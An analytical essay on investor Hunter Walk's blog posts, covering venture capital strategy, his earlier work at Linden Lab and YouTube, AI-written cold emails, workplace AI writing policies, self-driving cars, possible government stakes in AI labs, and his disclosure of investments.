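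He promises "epic returns (or at least markups)" to anyone who can do this well. A markup differs from a realized return because the gain is only on paper. Suppose a fund pays $250,000 for 2.5% of a company, and a year later a large firm invests at a valuation of $50 million. Before dilution, the stake is now worth $1.25 million, but the fund has received no cash and the company can still fail. A markup helps a new manager who needs to impress limited partners before raising a second fund. It is much less useful to Walk and Patel because they have no limited partners to impress.

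The idea is also hard to test. Until the two years are up, investors can't tell a pre-consensus investment from a company that large firms will never want. Walk gives no figures on how often anyone gets this right, and he wonders whether the idea is a framework, a mindset or "simply semantics".

The alternative is to buy into companies that are already in demand, and Walk reports a fairly good case for it. Some investors do so gladly and others shrug that it is "the game on the field", but both have an individual incentive to do it. In another post, on investors' rights to buy into later rounds, he adds a financial argument. If the biggest winners are now 10 or 100 times larger than in the last cycle, an investor can buy in late at a high price and still make 20 to 100 times the money in the best case. Ignoring dilution, a company that grows from $500 million to $50 billion returns as much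 per dollar as one that grows from $10 million to $1 billion. Shares in famous start-ups are also easier to resell before the company is sold or listed.

Founders also have a reason to care about consensus. *Is Non-Consensus Investing Overrated?* (Casado and Polovets, 2025) discusses the risks of building a company too far outside it, though Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the large firms that define the consensus. *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* (Walker, 2026) mostly agrees with critics of consensus investing, and argues that very large funds bidding up obvious ideas push venture capital towards enormous wins or total losses. A big fund can spread that risk over many companies more easily than two people investing their own savings.

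Walk says he and Patel have "failed to get excited" about what he calls an access strategy, which would mean putting small cheques into favoured companies at any stage and not caring whether they got to help or learn anything. He writes that this is not why they became investors, but he does not claim that buying into popular companies would lose money.

Homebrew's practice is closer to this than the post suggests. Since 2022 it has offered to be the first or last investor in a round, at almost any stage, and it still buys small stakes in sought-after companies. When Datacurve, which supplies coding data to AI developers, raised $15 million in October 2025, Homebrew thanked the founders for including it "amidst a ton of demand". Walk calls such investments a by-product of the strategy. They differ from an access strategy because he and Patel help after investing, though only the founders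 can judge that help.

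## How does this career show in Walk's writing on platforms and AI?

Walk draws freely on his old jobs when he writes about online platforms. His 2026 posts on AI hardly mention them, so readers have to make most of those connections themselves.

### Toilets in the metaverse

In 2021 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was promoting the metaverse, a set of simulated worlds that people would enter as avatars, and people began asking Walk what Second Life had taught him. He answered in *Avatars Don't Poop* that the metaverse would have toilets. Second Life's users built bathrooms even though their avatars didn't need them. People carry some habits of ordinary life into a virtual world and drop others, and the engineers who build it may not guess which. Walk concludes that these engineers need to work with anthropologists.

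He also recommends the work of Nick Yee, who studied and surveyed players of online games between 2002 and 2009. Walk mentions that avatars tend to gather in clusters, spaced much as people space themselves in conversation, although nothing in a digital world requires it. This is better evidence than the toilets, which could be jokes or props to make a house look finished, because few people think about where their avatar is standing.

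Second Life never had very many users, which limits what can be learned from them. The people who furnished bathrooms liked Second Life enough to stay, but most of the public did not. Walk notes that Minecraft and Roblox, which were more successful, are less realistic. An anthropologist who studied only Second Life's residents might have advised Linden Lab to add more of the everyday detail that other people could do without. Walk's case for studying users still holds, but the study would have to include people who tried Second Life and left.

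Walk makes the link to Linden Lab himself. The essay's subtitle promises lessons from "my own years building a virtual world".

### Brand safety

In *Homebrew's Hunter Walk*, an interview with the media and marketing publication Digiday, Walk argues that advertisers sometimes overreact about "brand safety", which means keeping their ads away from offensive or dangerous material. He says viewers understand what they are watching better than advertisers assume, and do not react to a badly placed ad as a chief marketing officer would. The interview probably dates from late 2017 or later, because Walk praises Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, for planning to hire thousands of content reviewers.

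Digiday notes that after each scandal the argument dies down and marketers keep spending on the same platforms. That fits Walk's view that the alarm is exaggerated, but it would fit equally well if advertisers were alarmed and had few other places to reach so many people.

His argument also leaves out that on YouTube, as on AdSense, part of what an advertiser pays can go to the person who made the content. A company could reasonably refuse to fund an extremist even if no customer would think less of it for the ad.

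Walk applies similar reasoning to live video. He doubts that platforms should have held it back until they could prevent "100 terrible ways" of using it, since that would have punished the 99% of people doing something interesting. He would trust people first and build systems to stop anyone who abuses that trust from doing so again. This works well enough for spam or insults, but poorly when someone broadcasts a killing, because closing the account afterwards does nothing for the victim.

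Walk concedes that platforms had spent too little on customer support and content review, and that when a service reaches a billion people, a single error can affect thousands. During his time at YouTube, he admits, a discussion of content quality "meant dogs on skateboard, not politics". He says he and his colleagues were too optimistic in thinking that a site where anyone could upload what they had seen would be a platform for truth. In 2012, he told reporters that he saw online awareness turn into activism all the time.

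Walk himself makes the connection to YouTube. He does not mention Linden Lab in the interview, but a reader might also see a connection there because it faced the same problem of misuse.

### AI-written pitches

Walk long tried to send at least a courtesy reply to every first email from a stranger, especially from founders and people trying to get into technology. He did it mainly out of respect for the effort, though Homebrew found at least one great investment this way. In a post published between 30 August and mid-November 2026, he writes that he may have to give up the habit because of AI slop, low-effort material that people produce in bulk with AI. Typical examples praise a blog post he never wrote, or cite an odd company from Homebrew's portfolio as the reason he would be an ideal investor.

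A personal email used to take time to write, so Walk could infer something about the sender from receiving one. Software can now imitate personal attention with almost no effort from the sender. Walk calls the result a digital tragedy of the commons, in which each sender gains a little by sending more, but together they ruin email for people who write with care.

Others have the same complaint. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who has never knowingly finished an AI-written email that a person had signed, and who compares reading one to being lied to. In *I analyzed 4 years of my inbox*, Snyder reports that cold sales mail "shot way up" between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and links the rise to ChatGPT. But this was one executive's inbox, and part of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

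Walk considers two remedies. His email program, Superhuman, has bought GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, and he assumes it will soon offer to send such messages to spam. He worries about false positives and about senders who learn to evade the filter. Suppose an investor receives 200 cold emails in a month, 20 written by people and the rest by AI. A filter that catches 95% of the AI emails and wrongly catches 5% of the human ones would let through 9 AI emails and 19 human ones. The inbox would be much better, but one sincere person a month would get no answer and never learn why. The filter would also penalise a founder with a good idea and weak English who used AI to tidy the wording.

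The other remedy is to rate individual senders by how likely they are to interest the recipient. Under such a system, Walk writes, "you don't need an intro, but you do need a footprint". However, the people he most wants to hear from are often newcomers, who have the smallest footprints. AI can also fake a convincing trail of posts and profiles.

Walk's advice in an earlier post offers a partial way round this. He suggested that someone who wants a job in developer relations should start running free workshops on a company's product, then show the company the results. Such work leaves evidence that is hard to fake, though this approach favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

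Some investors use automation too. In June Walk recommended the climate investment firm MCJ's account of how it uses AI in hiring and in finding founders. MCJ warned that good candidates can tell when outreach is too templated, which is similar to Walk's own complaint about messages sent to investors.

Walk does not connect any of this to his earlier jobs. The closest precedent is at Linden Lab, where users could rate one another and cut off unwelcome acquaintances, but there is no evidence that Walk designed either feature.

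### Rules for writing with AI

Companies have begun to set rules for how their staff write with AI. On 30 August, Walk (2026) recommended the policy of Clay, which sells software for finding and contacting potential customers, in *Does Your Startup Have an AI Writing Policy Yet?* Under the policy's four principles, employees must stand behind every idea and sentence, treat writing as a form of thinking, spend more time writing a document than people spend reading it, and remember that longer is not better.

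Sophie Alpert, the Clay engineer who wrote the policy, argues in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (2026) that a text's structure and wording determine which ideas stand out, so a model that rewrites a person's notes also changes what they emphasise. That person may then send colleagues a claim, or a degree of confidence, that nobody intended. Alpert wrote the rules for engineers, but the version Clay (2026) published applies to all employees whenever they use AI to write something other people will see.

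The rule about time is hard to apply because it could refer to the time each reader spends or the time all readers spend combined. If 60 people each spend ten minutes on a memo, the writer would have to spend either more than ten minutes, which is hardly a constraint, or more than ten hours, which is absurd for routine work. A few weeks later, Walk recommended a more practical version from Mercury, which provides banking software for businesses. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, asks staff to take extra time whenever more than two people will read something.

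The policy may also become outdated quickly, because Alpert's case rests partly on what AI models could do in 2026. Alpert also hopes that better tools will one day help people think.

Walk adds little argument of his own. Passing on another company's policy suggests that he liked it, but is weak evidence of anything else. The policy resembles the community standards he wrote at Linden Lab, since both are written rules for people with powerful new tools, but he does not make that connection himself.

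### "Non-technical" as a choice

Walk expects the same employees to use AI for much more than writing. In *Three Words That It's Time For Us To Leave Behind*, published on 21 July, Walk (2026) listed "non-technical" among the expressions he wanted to retire. He argues that online courses and no-code tools had already weakened the distinction between technical and non-technical people, and that AI has ended it. Being non-technical, he writes, is now "merely a choice, and a very bad one". He still expects people to differ in skill and training, and does not expect engineering to disappear as a discipline.

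His example of the outdated phrase is "a non-technical product manager". That comes close to describing Walk at Linden Lab, where he did product management as a self-described "non-engineer". He does not mention this, although it would have helped his case, because he knows from experience that such a person can be useful, and presumably also what it is like to depend on others to build everything.

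*No one is "non-technical"*, an essay on the site Everything Changes, criticizes the same label for a different reason. The oldest sense of "technical" refers to expertise in any art or subject, so designers, researchers and recruiters are already technical. On this view, the prefix "non" disparages their skills, and Walk's advice doesn't fix this because he still measures people by how close they come to engineering. Walk could fairly reply that a recruiter who can automate a tedious task is better off than one who has to wait for an engineer, but he could make that point without calling the recruiter non-technical until then.

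Another difficulty is that learning takes time, and someone has to pay for it. Walk's favourite example is Ambrook, a start-up that makes financial tools for farms and other small businesses. Ambrook says that four times as many customers signed up in January as a year earlier, and that it realised its engineers could not build every internal tool it needed. After the tax season it ran "Momentum Month", six weeks in which all staff learned to identify, build, run and evaluate their own AI workflows.

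In *Let's Learn Together* on 25 June, Walk (2026) praised Ambrook for publishing the materials and for treating constant learning as a career opportunity instead of a threat. He gave no figures for hours saved or errors made. Ambrook's staff were already comfortable with technology, so other companies may find it harder. The organisers wrote that six weeks "doesn't make a team fluent in everything". If a keen team needs six weeks of its employer's time to get started, "choice" is too strong a word for people whose employers offer them nothing.

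### Self-driving cars and other machines

On 21 June, Walk linked to an essay by the technology writer Om Malik, who asked why people forgive failures they can blame on a person but not those they blame on a machine. Walk agreed, and complained that the public holds self-driving cars to a much stricter standard than human drivers. He said this confuses well-intentioned people who can make something better but not perfect.

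Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance and automated cars would kill 80. A regulator who keeps the cars off the road until they would kill only 10 allows 20 avoidable deaths each time people drive that distance.

There is still a good reason to be stricter with machines. A fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once, whereas one driver's mistake does not automatically lead other drivers to make it. A regulator therefore needs to know how the cars might fail together, as well as how they perform on average. Walk had made a similar point when he told Digiday that one error on a huge platform affects thousands of people.

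Walk set aside a less well-intentioned group who believe they should never have to listen to regulators or the public. He did not name them or say which rules he would support. He also did not mention Homebrew's investment in the self-driving car company Cruise. That experience may have influenced his view of the technology, but this is an inference.

In May, Walk was similarly hopeful about a South Korean service in which a bot phones older people to check on them. He called this use of AI "not dystopian" and thought it deserved public money as well as private investment. According to the New York Times article he quoted, the bot had flagged hundreds of emergencies, including one in which a woman with mild dementia had got lost. That is encouraging, but judging the service would also require knowing how many false alarms it raised and how many emergencies it missed. Walk also looked forward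 to such systems providing companionship, and a count of emergencies doesn't help decide whether a bot should do that.

### Government as a buyer of last resort

In another post, from between 30 August and mid-November 2026, Walk wonders whether prolonged trouble in the AI market would lead the US government to buy shares or debt in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps in firms that rent out computing power for AI. Officials might decide that owning part of these companies was in the national interest. He puts the chance at "nonzero".

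OpenAI executives had already raised the idea. Gizmodo reported in November 2025 that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expected a federal "backstop" for its data-centre financing. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". The White House's AI adviser soon responded that there would be no bailout.

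Walk's best evidence is that the government has already bought into other companies. He mentions Intel, and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies. OpenAI's projected losses are also large enough to make the question serious. According to the same article, OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion in total between 2023 and 2029.

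But buying a stake in a chipmaker does not commit a government to rescuing an AI company. If OpenAI failed, another company could buy its models and computers and hire its staff. The government could protect the technology and let the shareholders lose their money. A rescue would also encourage investors to take bigger risks. Walk doesn't discuss these objections, and his "nonzero" estimate is so cautious that almost nothing could prove it wrong.

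He also does not recommend a rescue. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) calls for nationalization and argues that market incentives had already turned both companies away from the public interest.

The post doesn't refer to Walk's career, but it is relevant to his investments. Homebrew has backed the chip designer MatX and the data supplier Datacurve, and a rescue of the largest AI companies would probably help both.

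### Heart and the moral compass

Walk complains more about people's conduct in the AI boom than about the technology. His post of 2 June, *With all the AI money sloshing around* (Walk, 2026), starts from the old belief that start-up shares should be hard to sell. If nobody can cash out early, founders, staff and investors all have "skin in the game" and work towards the same long-term result. Walk thinks this no longer holds. Shareholders can sell to other investors before a company is listed, good employees can leave for a better offer at any time, and venture capitalists get rich from fees whether or not they are good at their jobs.

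He now also looks for "heart in the game". By this he means founders who will not abandon their companies for a job offer, teams who care about the problem and one another, and investors who take real risks. Ambrook is again the example, because its staff could probably earn more at a leading AI company.

This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that nobody has to sacrifice "economics". If Ambrook's staff could earn more elsewhere, they are giving up income. Investors also benefit when talented people stay for below-market pay, so an investor who praises such loyalty is partly praising what is good for investors. And once founders learn that investors are looking for heart, they have good reason to fake it.

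Walk's criticism of fees carries more weight because he gave them up himself in 2022, though he does not mention that in the post.

Walk returned to the theme on 29 June, after Malik died at 59. Malik had founded Gigaom, a blog about Silicon Valley, and Daring Fireball's *Om Malik, Whose Blog Shaped How Silicon Valley Saw Itself, Dies* (2026) quotes the New York Times on his mixture of "hot scoops and sharp opinions". In *Celebrate People like Om Malik and Susan Wojcicki When They’re Alive* (2026), Walk remembers Malik and Wojcicki as friends who were successful as well as kind, generous and approachable. He contrasts them with an industry whose moral compass seems to be "spinning right now", and urges readers to find and celebrate others like them.

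In a later post, Walk explains why he prefers role models to mentors. A mentor has time for only a few people, but anyone can learn from a role model at a distance and copy one part of that person's life without approving of the rest.

Good examples may not be enough to overcome strong incentives. Schneier on Security observes that the founders of the AI labs also promised that they alone could be trusted, before commercial pressure changed their companies. If that is right, the industry needs rules and different incentives at least as much as it needs admirable people. Walk does not say who has behaved badly or how. A search of his blog found no posts on trust and safety at AI companies or on training data and copyright.

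The tribute also leaves out the professional side of his friendship with Wojcicki, who recruited him to the AdSense product group. Readers who know this can see the post as both a friend's farewell and a judgement on someone he had worked for.

### What Walk discloses

Walk's blog is subtitled "Self-Aware Self-Promotion", and he is open about being an investor. He is less consistent about disclosing his stakes in companies he praises.

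| Company | Where he recommends it in 2026 | What he tells readers about his interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Post on its writing principles | He is a "happy small investor" |
| Ambrook | Posts of 2 June, 25 June and 21 July | He is happy "to support them", and its training led to discussion among Homebrew's founders |
| Clay | Post of 30 August | Nothing, and he may have no stake |
| Junova, an airfare refund service | Notes beneath several posts | A friend started it, and his referral link gives new users a discount |

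The Mercury disclosure is a few words in brackets, which is enough. The wording about Ambrook strongly suggests that Homebrew has invested, but "support" could also mean advice or enthusiasm, and the July post doesn't include even that hint. Regular readers probably know which companies Homebrew backs, but someone who follows a link to a single post may not.

An undisclosed stake matters more for the praise that other companies can't check. They can try Ambrook's training materials, which it published, but they have to take Walk's word that its staff are emotionally invested in their work.
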